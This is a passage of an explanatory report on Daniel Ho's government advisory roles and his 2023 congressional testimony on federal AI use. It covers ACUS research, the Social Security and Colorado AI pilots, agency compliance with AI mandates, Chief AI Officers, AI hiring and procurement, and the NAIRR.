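# Daniel Ho's government advisory roles and congressional testimony on AI

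## Which public posts has Daniel Ho held, and what did they involve?

Daniel E. Ho is a professor of law and political science at Stanford University. He studies administrative law (the law governing how agencies work), regulation and discrimination law, and much of his research concerns how government uses data and artificial intelligence (AI). He has a doctorate from Harvard and a law degree from Yale, and he clerked for Judge Stephen F. Williams on the federal appeals court in Washington, according to his Stanford Law School faculty biography, *Daniel E. Ho*, as of 2026. According to an older CV, he joined the Stanford law faculty in 2006 and began directing the Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab (RegLab) in 2018. RegLab builds data and AI tools with government agencies and tests whether they work. Its partners have included the Internal Revenue Service, the Environmental Protection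 Agency and Santa Clara County.

Ho has also held seven advisory posts. The 2026 biography lists two as current, both in California, and five as past, without giving dates. Stanford Law School's *Daniel E. Ho*, a shorter biography for a 2024 conference, lists all five as current, so they ended between the two biographies. Stanford Law School's *Stanford's Daniel Ho Appointed as Advisor to Biden Administration's National Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reported his first AI appointment in April 2022, and a newsletter from the Committee on National Statistics (CNSTAT, 2023) welcomed him as a new member in January 2023. *ABA Launches Task Force To Study Promise, Peril Of AI* (Read, 2023) reported that the American Bar Association, the national body of the legal profession, launched its AI task force on 28 August 2023. Legal News' *ABA forms task force to study impact of AI on legal profession*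 lists Ho among the special advisors.

| Post | Dates on record | What the body can do |
|---|---|---|
| Member, National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC) | Appointed April 2022 for three years | Advise the White House |
| Member, Committee on National Statistics of the National Academies | New member in January 2023; over by 2026 | Advise the federal government on statistics |
| Public member, Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) | In post by May 2023; over by 2026 | Recommend better procedures to agencies |
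| Senior Advisor on Responsible AI, US Department of Labor | In post by May 2023; over by 2026 | The adviser counsels officials, who decide |
| Special Advisor, American Bar Association task force on law and AI | Task force began August 2023; over by 2026 | Study the subject and inform lawyers |
| Member, California Innovation Council | Since December 2025 | Advise the state on technology policy |
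| Emerging Technology Accelerator, California | Since December 2025 | Build and evaluate products with state agencies |

None of these posts gave Ho the power to make rules or give orders to agencies. ACUS is a federal agency, but other agencies may decline its recommendations, which concern organisation and procedure rather than substantive policy, according to Ballotpedia's *Administrative Conference of the United States*. Its "public members" are appointed from outside the federal government. The Bar Association is a private body. Its task force had 17 members, a 13-member advisory council and seven special advisers, according to ABA Journal's *ABA's AI task force will provide lawyers with practical tips*, and it began with a series of public programmes for lawyers.

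### Statutes, orders, memos and witnesses

Advice like this changes what agencies do only when someone with authority adopts it. The most durable option is for Congress to pass a statute, which normally needs the president's signature and binds agencies until Congress repeals it or a court strikes it down. The president can also instruct the executive branch through an executive order, but the next president can revoke it without asking Congress. A memo from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) ranks below both and tells agencies how to carry out a statute or an order, often with deadlines and minimum standards.

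The lower two can change quickly, as they did at the Department of Labor. President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023. OMB then issued memo M-24-10, and the department responded with its *Department of Labor Compliance Plan for OMB Memoranda M-24-10* (2024). President Trump rescinded Biden's order on the day he took office in January 2025, according to the law firm Cooley's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2025). Later that year, the department wrote a new plan for a new memo, M-25-21.

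Ho testified to both the Senate and the House in 2023. A congressional committee invites witnesses to submit a written statement, speak for a few minutes and answer questions. Witnesses have no vote, and the committee can ignore their advice.

### The Department of Labor

The details of the Labor post are the hardest of the seven to establish. Its earliest firm date is 16 May 2023, when Ho testified to the Senate. Stanford's introduction to the published text, *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (Ho, 2023), lists him as Senior Advisor on Responsible AI to the Department of Labor. Ho didn't mention the post in his statement to the senators. He introduced himself through his Stanford positions and NAIAC, noted that RegLab works with many federal agencies, and said that he was speaking in his personal capacity. An undated page of the Stanford Department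 of Political Science still lists him in the job, but it also lists him on NAIAC and is probably out of date. None of the Stanford biographies gives his start date, his end date or the office he advised.

The title is also easy to confuse with a more powerful one. When the department named its deputy chief information officer, Louis Charlier, as Chief AI Officer, a spokesperson said his duties included serving as its "senior advisor for AI", according to MeriTalk's *Labor Dept Taps Deputy CIO Louis Charlier as CAIO*. Charlier's job was to coordinate the department's use of AI and manage the risks, and there is no sign that Ho had any such authority.

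RegLab's work with the department is much better documented. Department staff and RegLab members together described three projects in an April 2024 article, *Introducing Artificial Intelligence Adjudicator Assistance (AIAA)* (Zeichner, Perez and colleagues, 2024). One explored AI for unemployment claims, using data from Colorado's labor agency. Another piloted tools for deciding workers' compensation claims, and in the third RegLab contributed to the department's guide to trustworthy AI. Ho is a co-author, listed under RegLab rather than the department. The article does not state that his advisory post was connected to the lab's projects.

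The guide was meant to turn general principles for the department's own use of AI into working practices that met the OMB memo. In its September 2024 plan, the department called the guide a "cornerstone" of its strategy and credited Stanford University, but did not name Ho. The chapters on innovation and governance in the U.S. Department of Labor's *Department of Labor Compliance Plan* (2025) don't mention the guide. For the minimum safeguards on high-impact systems, the department now planned to use a toolkit from a working group of federal Chief AI Officers. It is unclear whether staff still consult the Stanford guide.

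The department got more attention for the eight voluntary principles on AI and worker well-being that it published on 16 May 2024 for private employers and the developers who supply them. *DOL Issues Artificial Intelligence Principles*, by Kelley, Wang and O'Brien, lists them. One, which the department called its "North Star", is that workers should have a real say in the AI systems used at their workplaces. Developers should build the systems ethically, and organisations should govern them with human oversight. Employers should be open about their use of AI, respect labor rights, use AI to help workers do their jobs, support those whose jobs it changes, and limit what they do with workers' data. Kelley and colleagues, who write for employers, judged some of the principles considerably weaker than the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

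Biden's executive order had required the department to write the principles. The department said it drew on public listening sessions and on input from workers, unions, researchers, academics, employers and developers. It named no individual adviser, so the principles can't be attributed to Ho, though he held his post at about the time they came out.

The principles didn't last long. Cullen (2025) reported in *AI Guidance About-Face Shouldn't Alter Employers' Approach* that the U.S. Department of Labor added a longer set of best practices in October 2024 and took it down in the week after Trump's inauguration. The department's AI page in 2026 lists a compliance plan, its AI strategies and an inventory of AI uses, but not the principles. Because the principles had never been binding, removing them lifted no legal duty from employers, and Cooley's lawyers reminded clients that the discrimination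 and wage laws behind them still applied.

### The unemployment claims trial

Of the three RegLab projects, the one on unemployment claims has a published result. US workers can generally collect unemployment benefits only if they lost their job through no fault of their own. State employees called adjudicators decide who qualifies. If the worker and employer disagree about what happened, the adjudicator has to send both of them questions, which can take weeks. In February 2024, Andrew Stettner, who ran the Labor Department's unemployment modernization office, told Nextgov/FCW that the aim was to learn from old claims, not to build something for live use (*Labor Department experiments with AI in unemployment systems*, 2024).

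The first idea was to have AI sort simple claims from complicated ones. After watching adjudicators work, RegLab's researchers decided to have it help them write questions instead. Many adjudicators kept private spreadsheets of questions to copy, paste and edit. The new tool used two language models. One read a claim and suggested topics to follow up, and the other drafted questions on the topics the adjudicator picked. Colorado's data could not leave its secure system, so the team had to use models that it could run there. It chose a small one, a version of Meta's Llama 3 that it had trained on 46,000 examples from experienced staff.

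*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026), on which Ho is the last author, reports a randomized trial of the tool. Eight Colorado adjudicators, who switched each week between working with and without the tool, drafted questions for 200 old claims in which the worker had quit. Each claim went to four adjudicators, two with the tool and two without. Six reviewers from the state's quality assurance team and senior management then compared the drafts in pairs, without knowing who or what had written them.

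The tool saved an average of four seconds per draft, which was not statistically significant, and reviewers had no clear preference between drafts written with and without it. Questionnaires got slightly longer, at 4.3 questions instead of 3.8. All eight adjudicators still called the tool useful and said they would use it at least sometimes, though only half thought it saved them time.

An agency might well have reached the opposite conclusion from this trial, and bought the tool, if it had looked only at the happy users and at one comparison. In that comparison, reviewers preferred the model's unedited drafts to the questionnaires Colorado had sent out at the time in 54% of cases, and preferred the old questionnaires in 31%. But the reviewers also preferred what the adjudicators wrote without AI during the trial to the old questionnaires, by 56% to 26%, so much of the apparent gain may have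 had nothing to do with AI. Magesh and colleagues suggest that the participants may have been better than average, that they had no backlog pressing on them, or that they took more care because they were in a study. They also write that the model "significantly outperformed" the old questionnaires, which is too strong, because that comparison rested on 90 pairs and had a p-value of 0.1, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

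Two adjudicators said the tool often showed them topics they would have missed, and their unaided drafts had been weaker than their colleagues'. Reviewers clearly preferred the drafts these two wrote with AI assistance. If that held up, the tool could make decisions depend less on which adjudicator a claimant gets. But the result comes from only two people, whom the researchers picked out by their answers to a survey given after they had used the tool. It would take a larger trial with new staff to know. The model is also tiny by 2026 standards, so the findings may not apply to stronger models.

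The team briefed officials from OMB and the Council of Economic Advisers at the White House. In 2026 the project won an AI in Action Award from the Center for Civic Futures, a nonprofit that works on AI in government. The award recognised the quality of the evaluation, according to Stanford Law School's *Stanford RegLab and Colorado Labor Department Receive Award for AI Adjudication Tool*. In July 2026, Ho said in Stanford RegLab's *Arnold Ventures Features RegLab's Work in Colorado* that "evaluation really is the critical thing" for telling useful tools from "AI snake oil". Arnold Ventures helped fund the pilot, which its Justin Milner called "a model for other states".

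### California

Ho's current posts are with the California state government. On 16 December 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom launched the California Innovation Council, a group of outside experts, to help the state with its technology policy (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, *Governor Newsom launches new initiatives to partner with tech policy experts*, 2025). Its four working groups cover child safety online, fraud, government services, and jobs and economic development. Ho is one of seven outside experts in the group on modernizing government services, which the state's Government Operations Agency leads.

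On the same day, Newsom launched the Emerging Technology Accelerator, which sets up formal partnerships between the state and six organisations that will help to "design, develop, deploy, and evaluate" products for public services. One of the six is Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), where Ho is a senior fellow. His Stanford biography says he serves on both the accelerator and the council.

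The two overlap heavily. Six of the seven experts in Ho's working group come from the accelerator's partners: Stanford, UC Berkeley, the Mozilla Foundation, the Tech Talent Project, U.S. Digital Response and Nava Labs. So most of the people advising California on how to modernize its services belong to organisations that will help build the new ones. They know the practical work, but they also have an interest in which projects go ahead. The governor's announcement sets no deadline for either body and gives the council no power over state agencies.

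## What did he contribute to the Administrative Conference of the United States?

Ho contributed to ACUS mainly as a researcher, co-writing two reports that it commissioned. *Government by Algorithm* (Engstrom, Ho and colleagues, 2020) surveyed the use of AI across the federal government, and a 2021 report covered how agencies check the quality of their decisions. He also served as a public member, with a vote on ACUS's recommendations, but there is little evidence of what he did in that role.

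### How ACUS makes recommendations

By statute, ACUS has 75 to 101 members. The president appoints a full-time chairman for five years, with the Senate's consent. Members include the heads of independent regulatory commissions, or people they send in their place, and senior officials from other agencies. The chairman appoints the public members for two-year terms, with the approval of ACUS's governing Council. Most public members are law professors or practising lawyers. They work unpaid, according to ACUS's *Administrative Conference Appoints New Public Members and Senior Fellows* (2020).

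A recommendation usually starts with a research report, often by a law professor. A committee of members uses the report to draft a proposal. The Council then sends the proposal to all members with its own views, as the U.S. Code's *Organization of the Conference* provides. The full membership, known as the Assembly, debates the proposal and votes.

The Assembly doesn't always pass a draft the first time. In June 2021, it considered a proposal that Congress fix some technical problems in the laws on challenging agencies in court. An amended version came back for a vote by email that September, according to ACUS's *Notice of Public Meeting of the Assembly of the Administrative Conference* (2021).

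Judge Patricia Millett of the federal appeals court in Washington wrote in 2023 that ACUS's "only power is to persuade". Still, most of the about 200 recommendations ACUS issued in its first 30 years took effect at least in part, according to Stetson University's *Law Professor Louis Virelli named to federal academic consultative group* (2021).

### Ho's term as a public member

Ho was probably not yet a member when he worked on the first report. Its author notes, from February 2020, identify his co-author Catherine Sharkey as a public member, but not Ho. ACUS appointed eight public members that August, including another co-author, David Freeman Engstrom, but not Ho. In August 2021, Stetson University listed him in a new group of academics consulting for ACUS, a role separate from membership. By April 2022, Stanford Law School was describing him as a public member.

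Ho's term at ACUS was over by 2026. The biography on his Stanford University website doesn't give its start date or name his committee. ACUS is still running. In June 2026 it announced a new public member whose term would start on 1 July, according to EPPC (2026), the think tank where the new member works.

Because Ho's start date is missing, it is unclear whether he was a member when the Assembly voted in December 2021 to adopt a recommendation based on his second report. His influence as a member is hard to trace in any case, because ACUS issues recommendations in the name of the whole Assembly, though the two research reports carry his name.

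### Government by Algorithm

The Office of the Chair commissioned the first report, according to ACUS. Ho wrote it with Engstrom, who also teaches law at Stanford, Sharkey of New York University, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then a California Supreme Court justice. Law and computer science students did much of the groundwork. According to a disclaimer at the front, the opinions are the authors' own and not necessarily those of ACUS.

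Ho and his co-authors wanted to know how many agencies were using AI, and for what. They started with ACUS's list of roughly 300 federal agencies and dropped the military and intelligence bodies and any agency with fewer than 400 employees, which left 142. They tried surveying officials, but found it more reliable to search the web for each agency. They searched between January and August 2019, using agency websites, news articles, congressional testimony and other public sources.

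They counted only machine learning, in which software learns patterns from data. This ruled out older "expert systems", whose rules people write by hand, as well as conventional statistics and simple automation such as online case management. An agency also had to intend the tool for its core work, so a research paper by a government economist did not count.

By this definition, 64 of the 142 agencies (45%) had "experimented" with AI, and the team found 157 separate uses. But the 64 include agencies that were only planning to use AI, and just 53 of the uses, about a third, were fully deployed. The survey therefore shows that interest in AI was widespread in government by 2019, but not that nearly half of agencies were using it. The team may have missed some uses because it could find only what agencies had made public.

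AI use was also concentrated in a few agencies. Engstrom and colleagues write that about 7% of the agencies accounted for 70% of the uses. But the top ten agencies they list, which are 7% of the 142, account for only 77 of the 157 uses, or about half. The discrepancy may come from counting whole departments for one figure and the agencies within them for the other.

Agency staff had built 84 of the 157 AI tools, contrary to a common assumption that agencies buy their AI from contractors. *Government by Algorithm* uses this finding to argue that the government should hire more technical experts, who would understand an agency's work better than outsiders and could judge what contractors were selling.

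Computer scientists on the team then rated each tool's sophistication as lower, medium, or higher. Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, counted as lower, a carefully tuned random forest, which combines many decision trees, as medium, and deep learning, which uses large neural networks, as higher. The team gave 12% of the uses the top rating. That figure makes the government look worse than the evidence warrants, because 61% of the uses had too little public information to be rated. Of the uses the team could rate, 31% got the top rating.

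Sophistication is probably also the wrong thing to measure. *Government by Algorithm* argues that simpler tools make it harder for agencies to become more accurate and efficient. But in one of its case studies, the Patent and Trademark Office abandoned a search engine that was advanced for its time. The only people who reported liking it had computer science backgrounds. The Social Security Administration had more success with simpler methods, because people who had decided cases themselves chose what to build.

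The paper's most useful proposal for testing AI was that agencies set aside a random sample of cases for people to decide without it. Comparing those decisions with the ones made using AI would show whether the software had gone wrong or staff had started to trust it too much.

A reviewer of the report in Jotwell, an online journal where law professors recommend new scholarship, began by complaining that administrative law scholars weren't paying enough attention to AI.

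### The Social Security pilot

Ho wrote the Social Security chapter with Derin McLeod. The Social Security Administration (SSA) pays benefits to people who cannot work because of a disability. A state agency decides each claim first, and the claimant can ask it to reconsider. The claimant can then go to a hearing before an administrative law judge, and after that to the SSA's Appeals Council. In 2016 the SSA received more than 2.5 million disability claims, and almost 700,000 went on to the hearing stage. Some judges granted benefits in over 90% of their cases and others in under 10%, so a claimant's chances could depend heavily on which judge they got.

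Gerald Ray, a senior official at the Appeals Council, had pushed for years to fix such problems with data. He was allowed to hire only attorneys, so he looked for ones who could also program.

In one pilot, the SSA tested whether adjudicators would work faster and make fewer mistakes if they handled similar appeals one after another. They would have to look up the relevant law only once, and would get to know it better. Adjudicators still got randomly chosen cases, but software suggested an order that grouped similar ones by details such as the claimant's age, impairments and home state. The SSA could have set up specialist units instead, but there were concerns that this would give some people heavier workloads.

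The SSA reported that processing time fell by 12%, and that appeals judges sent 7.5% fewer cases back to the attorneys who had worked on them. Engstrom and colleagues warn that these figures may be too high. Adjudicators chose whether to use the software, and those who did may have been more motivated than the rest. The SSA may also have been making other improvements at the same time. It was also unclear how the SSA had calculated the figures.

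Because cases were allocated randomly, adjudicators who used the software should not have had easier cases, on average, than those who didn't. But the users may still have been better or faster workers. Comparing the same adjudicators before and after they started using the software would deal with that problem, though not with the effect of any other changes in the office.

A pilot like this can show that the software runs in a real office, that some staff will use it, and that it is worth testing properly, but not how much of the 12% was due to the software. To measure that, the SSA could have randomly chosen which adjudicators got the suggested order, or had each adjudicator alternate between weeks with and without it, as RegLab later did in Colorado. Ho left out the caveats when he cited the pilot to the Senate in 2023.

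The SSA also built a model to find appeals likely to succeed, so it could move them up the queue. The model flagged about 10% of cases as likely to be granted in full, but adjudicators granted significantly fewer than that.

### Software that checks draft decisions

The SSA's most ambitious tool, Insight, checks draft decisions for more than 30 kinds of possible error. Kurt Glaze, an SSA attorney who became a programmer, was its main developer. "I developed the flags that I wanted to have available as an adjudicator," he told the researchers.

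Some of the checks are simple, such as whether a regulation cited in the draft exists. Harder checks include comparing what a claimant is physically able to do with the demands of the jobs that the draft says they could hold. Insight uses handwritten rules for some checks and machine learning for others, and the developers kept a check only if it was right more than 80% of the time. A person decides whether there is a real mistake and what to do about it.

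By the time of the report, staff had used Insight about 200,000 times at the Appeals Council and 70,000 times at the hearing stage, where they had to use it for decisions that granted a claim in full.

The evidence that Insight helped is mixed. In internal reports, the SSA credited it with faster processing and fewer returned cases at the Appeals Council. But when the agency's Inspector General surveyed users, only 30% said it made their work faster, though 80% found its flags accurate. The Inspector General recommended that the SSA work out how to measure whether Insight was meeting its goals.

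Engstrom and colleagues also worried that, even if Insight's flags were accurate, busy staff would come to rely on it and stop looking for the errors it doesn't cover. The check on job demands could mislead people even when the software worked perfectly, because it relied on a government dictionary of occupations last updated in the late 1990s.

### From research to recommendations

ACUS first took an official position on the subject in December 2020, in *Statement #20 Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The statement drew on *Government by Algorithm* and a second commissioned report, by the law professor Cary Coglianese. ACUS accepted that AI could make government cheaper and its decisions more consistent, but noted concerns that it could displace human judgement. The statement lists issues for agencies to consider, including transparency, harmful bias and whether they have the necessary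 technical skills.

Ho wrote his second report with the law professor David Marcus and with Gerald Ray, who had led the SSA's efforts. It covered quality assurance, the ways an agency checks its own decisions for mistakes. In an essay for The Regulatory Review, the three argued that appeals are not enough, because they correct errors one at a time and only for people who complain. If an agency keeps making the same mistake, many of the people affected will never appeal.

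However, Ho's earlier research had found that extra checks don't always help. In *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, Ho (2019) and several colleagues studied the Board of Veterans Appeals, which for years had picked draft decisions at random for an extra review. The random selection let them measure the review's effect far more reliably than the SSA could in its pilot. They found that the review made no appreciable difference to how many decisions veterans appealed or courts overturned.

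After the 2021 report, two ACUS committees proposed a recommendation, which the Assembly adopted that December as Recommendation 2021-10. The Federal Register (2022) published it the next month. The first footnote cites the report by Ho, Marcus and Ray.

ACUS's final text, *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (2021), recommends that agencies without a quality assurance system consider setting one up and that agencies with one review it. It says reviewers should be impartial, know the relevant law and have enough time for the job. They should check whether a decision was fair, accurate and consistent with similar ones, as well as whether it was quick. An agency that looks mainly at speed may overlook wrong decisions.

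Agencies also have to choose which cases to check. A small agency can check them all, while a large one can take a random sample or focus on the types of case that have caused trouble before. With a random sample, reviewers may spend much of their time on cases with nothing wrong, but focusing on known trouble spots risks missing new problems. Ho, Marcus and Ray thought AI might ease this trade-off, because software could check every draft before the agency issues it.

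ACUS was more cautious, advising agencies with large caseloads to "consider whether" to use AI to find possible errors. It said they should first have the expertise and data to do it well, and that the software should support human reviewers without replacing their judgement. Agencies also have a legal reason to be careful, because federal law bars them from rating the job performance of administrative law judges, and in 1984 a court found an earlier SSA programme for reviewing judges' decisions invalid.

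It is unclear how many agencies acted on the recommendation. ACUS set no deadline and did not ask them to report back. Many already had quality assurance systems, so an agency having one today doesn't show that ACUS or Ho influenced it. Better evidence would be an agency that changed its system after 2021 and cited the recommendation as the reason.

ACUS has also advised agencies on more specific uses of AI and related software. In June 2021 it adopted a recommendation on handling mass and computer-generated comments on proposed rules, which includes guidance on using technology to process them, according to ACUS. *Government by Algorithm* includes a chapter Ho co-wrote on such tools, though this doesn't show ACUS relied on it. Later recommendations covered automated legal guidance for the public (2022), algorithms for finding old rules that need revising (2023) and algorithms for enforcing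 the law (2024). Other scholars wrote the main research reports for these, including Sharkey for the one on old rules.

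## What did he tell the Senate about AI in government?

On 16 May 2023, Ho told the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee that federal agencies had too few people who understood AI. Until that changed, he argued, agencies would struggle to use or regulate it. "Government cannot govern AI if it does not understand AI," he wrote in his statement. He made four recommendations: put senior officials in charge of AI, create new routes into government for technical staff, change how agencies buy AI, and give researchers shared data and computing power.

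Ho's hearing was about the government's own use of AI. It drew less attention than another Senate hearing that day, where Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed licensing the most powerful models. The committee's page for Ho's hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2023), lists five witnesses: Ho; Taka Ariga, chief data scientist at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress; Lynne Parker of the University of Tennessee, who had run the White House's National AI Initiative Office; Richard Eppink of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Idaho; and the writer Jacob Siegel.

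Ho cited the Social Security pilot and the survey in *Government by Algorithm* to show what AI could do for agencies. His example of regulation came from research with several colleagues, which found that the Food and Drug Administration seemed to approve AI medical devices on evidence from a small number of hospitals. Software that works well in one hospital can do much worse in another, so an official who doesn't know this could easily approve a bad device.

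### The evidence that agencies were falling behind

Ho's main evidence was a study of whether agencies had obeyed existing law on AI. Stanford first published it as a white paper, *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* (2022). The peer-reviewed version is by Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*. It covers two executive orders by President Trump and one statute:

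- The 2019 order on AI leadership required agencies with relevant powers to publish plans for regulating AI.
- The 2020 order on trustworthy AI required most agencies to publish a yearly AI use case inventory, a list of the ways they use AI.
- The AI in Government Act of 2020 required, among other things, that the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) forecast how many AI staff each agency would need.

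The researchers went through all three line by line and counted 45 requirements. In October and November 2022, they searched for public evidence that agencies had met each one. For the plans and inventories, they checked the web address where the document was supposed to be, the agency's site, a general web search and the government's library at AI.gov. When a requirement was vague, they gave the agency the benefit of the doubt.

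The researchers could confirm that agencies had met about 27% of the requirements. Agencies had missed the deadline for another 16%, and the researchers couldn't tell for the remaining 58%. The study therefore mostly found a lack of public evidence, which is weaker than proof that agencies had broken the law. But agencies had met none of the statute's four requirements with deadlines on time. One of these, the workforce forecast due in July 2022, was still missing when Ho testified ten months later.

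Ho told the senators that 88% of agencies had failed to submit AI plans. The researchers had looked for plans from 41 agencies and found five. The Department of Energy's plan had "None" in every section. The Department of Health and Human Services had done much better, naming 11 statutes that gave it some power over AI.

That 88% is less certain than it sounded. The order left a White House committee to decide which agencies had to write plans. The researchers asked a committee member for the list, got no answer, and had to estimate it, so some of the 36 agencies without a plan may not have been required to write one. Ho's word "submit" was also too strong, because the study checked only whether agencies had posted their plans online. An agency that had sent its plan to OMB without posting it would have been counted as not complying.

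The inventories were easier to check. Of 220 agencies that seemed to be covered, 168 had no inventory, but many of those may not have used AI. So the researchers looked at 49 agencies where the survey for *Government by Algorithm* had found AI in 2019, and 23 of them (47%) had no inventory. A few may have dropped a prototype or a plan since 2019, but the 47% figure is still much better evidence of non-compliance than the figure for all 220.

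Agencies that did publish inventories left out important uses. Customs and Border Protection had a website about its facial recognition system for travellers, but its parent department's inventory omitted it. In 2023, FedScoop's *The government is struggling to track its AI. And that's a problem* reported a similar gap at the Transportation Security Administration, whose only listed use was a COVID-19 risk tool. The Department of Transportation had listed air traffic staff using ChatGPT to help write code, then deleted the entry as an "error" when reporters asked about it.

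GAO could question agencies directly, which makes its audit a useful check on the Stanford study. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (December 2023) covered 23 large civilian agencies. Ten had met all the requirements specific to them, 12 had met some, and one was exempt. Twenty agencies reported about 1,200 current or planned uses of AI, but only five of those agencies had given complete information. The auditors also confirmed that the White House science office had never told agencies which of them had to write AI plans, so much of the blame for the missing plans belongs to the White House.

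The government did not really dispute the findings. FedScoop cited the Stanford work in its own 2023 review, and the White House did not respond to its request for comment. When reporters followed up in August, an OMB spokesperson said that officials were working with agencies to "address issues with reporting" and that small agencies were new to the process, according to FedScoop's *OMB acknowledges issues with process for inventorying AI use cases*. At least eight agencies posted an inventory or an explanation after the white paper. Lawrence and colleagues welcomed this but could not say whether their research had prompted it.

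Ho's argument is weakest where he infers from missing documents that agencies lacked expertise. An agency doesn't need an AI specialist to post a list on a website. The study suggests other explanations: the instructions were vague, nobody punished agencies for ignoring them, and Trump signed the second order after losing the 2020 election, so staff may not have expected it to last. The outcome of Ho's recommendation on leadership suggests that clear instructions mattered a great deal.

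### Chief AI Officers

Ho wanted Congress to empower a Chief AI Officer in each agency. His model was the Evidence Act, which made agencies appoint officials responsible for data and evaluation. NAIAC had recommended the same idea in its first annual report, and Parker also asked the senators for it, along with a council to coordinate the new officers, as MeriTalk reported.

The White House acted before Congress did, through OMB memo M-24-10, which required agencies to name a Chief AI Officer by 27 May 2024 and publish a plan for complying with the memo by late September. Agencies also had until 1 December to put safeguards on AI that could affect people's rights or safety, such as letting travellers opt out of facial recognition at airports, according to Axios (2024).

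ACUS commissioned a follow-up study, again with Ho as the last author, to see whether agencies had met federal AI requirements. *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun et al., 2025) covered 266 agencies as of October 2024. Among the 35 largest, 33 had publicly named a Chief AI Officer and 30 (86%) had published a compliance plan or a statement that they didn't use AI.

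Wang and colleagues contrast that 86% with the 12% of agencies that had published plans under the 2019 order. The improvement is real, but the comparison exaggerates it because the old figure included many small regulators, while the new one covers only big agencies. Of all 266 agencies, just 55 (about 21%) had published a plan or statement. The privacy group EPIC read 31 of the plans and concluded that agencies had largely failed to meet the memo's goals for transparency and accountability.

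Of the Chief AI Officers whom agencies had named, 89% already had another senior job, most often chief information officer, so they may not have had much time for AI. Only one agency had hired its officer from outside government. About two-thirds of agencies hadn't asked Congress for any money specifically for AI. Those that had asked wanted an average of $270,000 to run the officer's office, enough to pay one or two people. The Defense Department was the exception, with a request for $435 million.

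After the change of president, OMB's 2025 memo, M-25-21, again told agencies to have a Chief AI Officer. It also kept the council that brings these officers together and the yearly inventories. Of Ho's four recommendations, this one has fared best, although he had asked Congress to act and the post is still based on a memo.

### Technical staff

Ho called the shortage of technical talent the biggest obstacle to the government's use and regulation of AI. He said fewer than 2% of new AI PhDs went to work in government, compared with 65% in industry and 28% in academia. The numbers came from the 2023 AI Index, a yearly report by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, where he was then an associate director. In December he told the House that the share going into government was under 1%.

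The figure covers only where people go after finishing an AI doctorate, though Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Witnesses Call For AI Transparency* (2023) reported it as the share of all AI personnel who work in government. It leaves out people without AI doctorates who build government software, such as the attorney behind the Social Security Administration's Insight. Agencies need some AI researchers, especially to regulate advanced models, but the figure doesn't show how many.

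He was more persuasive about why technical people leave government. One Stanford PhD student had joined an agency, found decades-old software and no advanced chips for running AI, and gone back to industry, and better pay would not have fixed those problems. Ho asked for career paths and meaningful work as well as new ways into government. He suggested building on partnerships with universities and companies and on the US Digital Service, a White House team of technologists. Parker thought it would be quicker to use existing schemes that bring in people temporarily from industry and academia.

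When Senator Maggie Hassan asked about automating government jobs, Ho said agencies should use AI to help their staff rather than replace them, because a person had to be in charge of these systems. *Oversight of AI* (2023), the law firm Gibson Dunn's summary of the hearing, also says he cited an estimate that the public sector needed about 40,000 more IT workers for cybersecurity.

The Biden administration made some progress. By May 2024, OPM had finished its overdue workforce forecast but still hadn't created the official AI job category required by law. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a later audit, found that agencies had carried out all 13 of the management and hiring requirements it checked from Biden's executive order.

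The Trump administration reversed much of this in 2025. In January, President Trump turned the US Digital Service into the home of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which led his campaign to cut federal staff and spending. Dozens of the service's technologists soon lost their jobs or resigned. In March, the General Services Administration shut down 18F, a team that built software with other agencies. That December, the administration announced a new programme, the US Tech Force, to hire about 1,000 technologists for two-year terms. The programme is the kind of new route into government that Ho wanted, though its two-year terms do not provide a career path.

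### Procurement

Agencies often buy AI from companies, and Ho thought they did it poorly. He recommended modular contracts, which split a large purchase into smaller ones, so that an agency can test and audit each part as it goes. He also wanted training for the staff who would use the systems. Congress had passed a law in 2022 to train contracting officials in AI, but he thought those officials couldn't evaluate it alone.

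The committee held another hearing on the subject, *Governing AI Through Acquisition and Procurement*, in September 2023. A bill followed in June 2024, the *Promoting Responsible Evaluation and Procurement to Advance Readiness for Enterprise-wide Deployment (PREPARED) for AI Act*. It did not become law before that Congress ended in January 2025.

As with Chief AI Officers, the rules have come from OMB instead. It issued a memo on buying AI in autumn 2024 and replaced it in April 2025 with M-25-22, which tells agencies to avoid depending on a single supplier. Modular contracts are one way to do that, so this part of Ho's advice fits the current policy. The problem he started with is harder, because an agency that can't judge a model won't know whether the first part of a contract went well enough to buy the second.

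### Shared data and computing

Ho's last recommendation was the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which would give academics, students and small businesses the computing power and data that big companies have. He had co-written an early blueprint for it in 2021. In January 2023 a federal task force proposed a version that would cost $2.6 billion over six years.

Ho saw value in government data as well as computing power. He argued that many of AI's harms came from training models on whatever was on the web, and that government data was more reliable and representative. His example was Landsat, a series of satellites that photograph the Earth. He said that after the government made the images free in 2008, they produced benefits worth $3 to $4 billion a year.

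Landsat images are easy to share because they contain little personal information, but the administrative records that NAIRR would open to researchers can include people's taxes, health and benefits. Ho specified that access should be secure, and he told the senators that the country needed a national data strategy. Eppink warned at the same hearing that years of discrimination can distort an agency's records. A model trained on those records may therefore be biased even if the data is complete and the software works as intended.

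The National Science Foundation started a NAIRR pilot in January 2024, with ten other federal agencies and 25 companies and other organisations contributing resources. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supported continuing NAIRR. But the pilot is far smaller than what the task force proposed, and no statute specifically establishes it. The CREATE AI Act, first introduced in July 2023, would provide one. The bill expired when that Congress ended, and its House sponsors reintroduced it in March 2025.

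### Harm, surveillance and censorship

Ho testified mainly about what government could achieve with more skill, while Eppink described what had already gone wrong. Eppink had worked on a class action for Idahoans with developmental and intellectual disabilities who lost Medicaid funds because of a flaw in the state's automated system. They couldn't challenge the decisions because the system was proprietary and they had no access to it.

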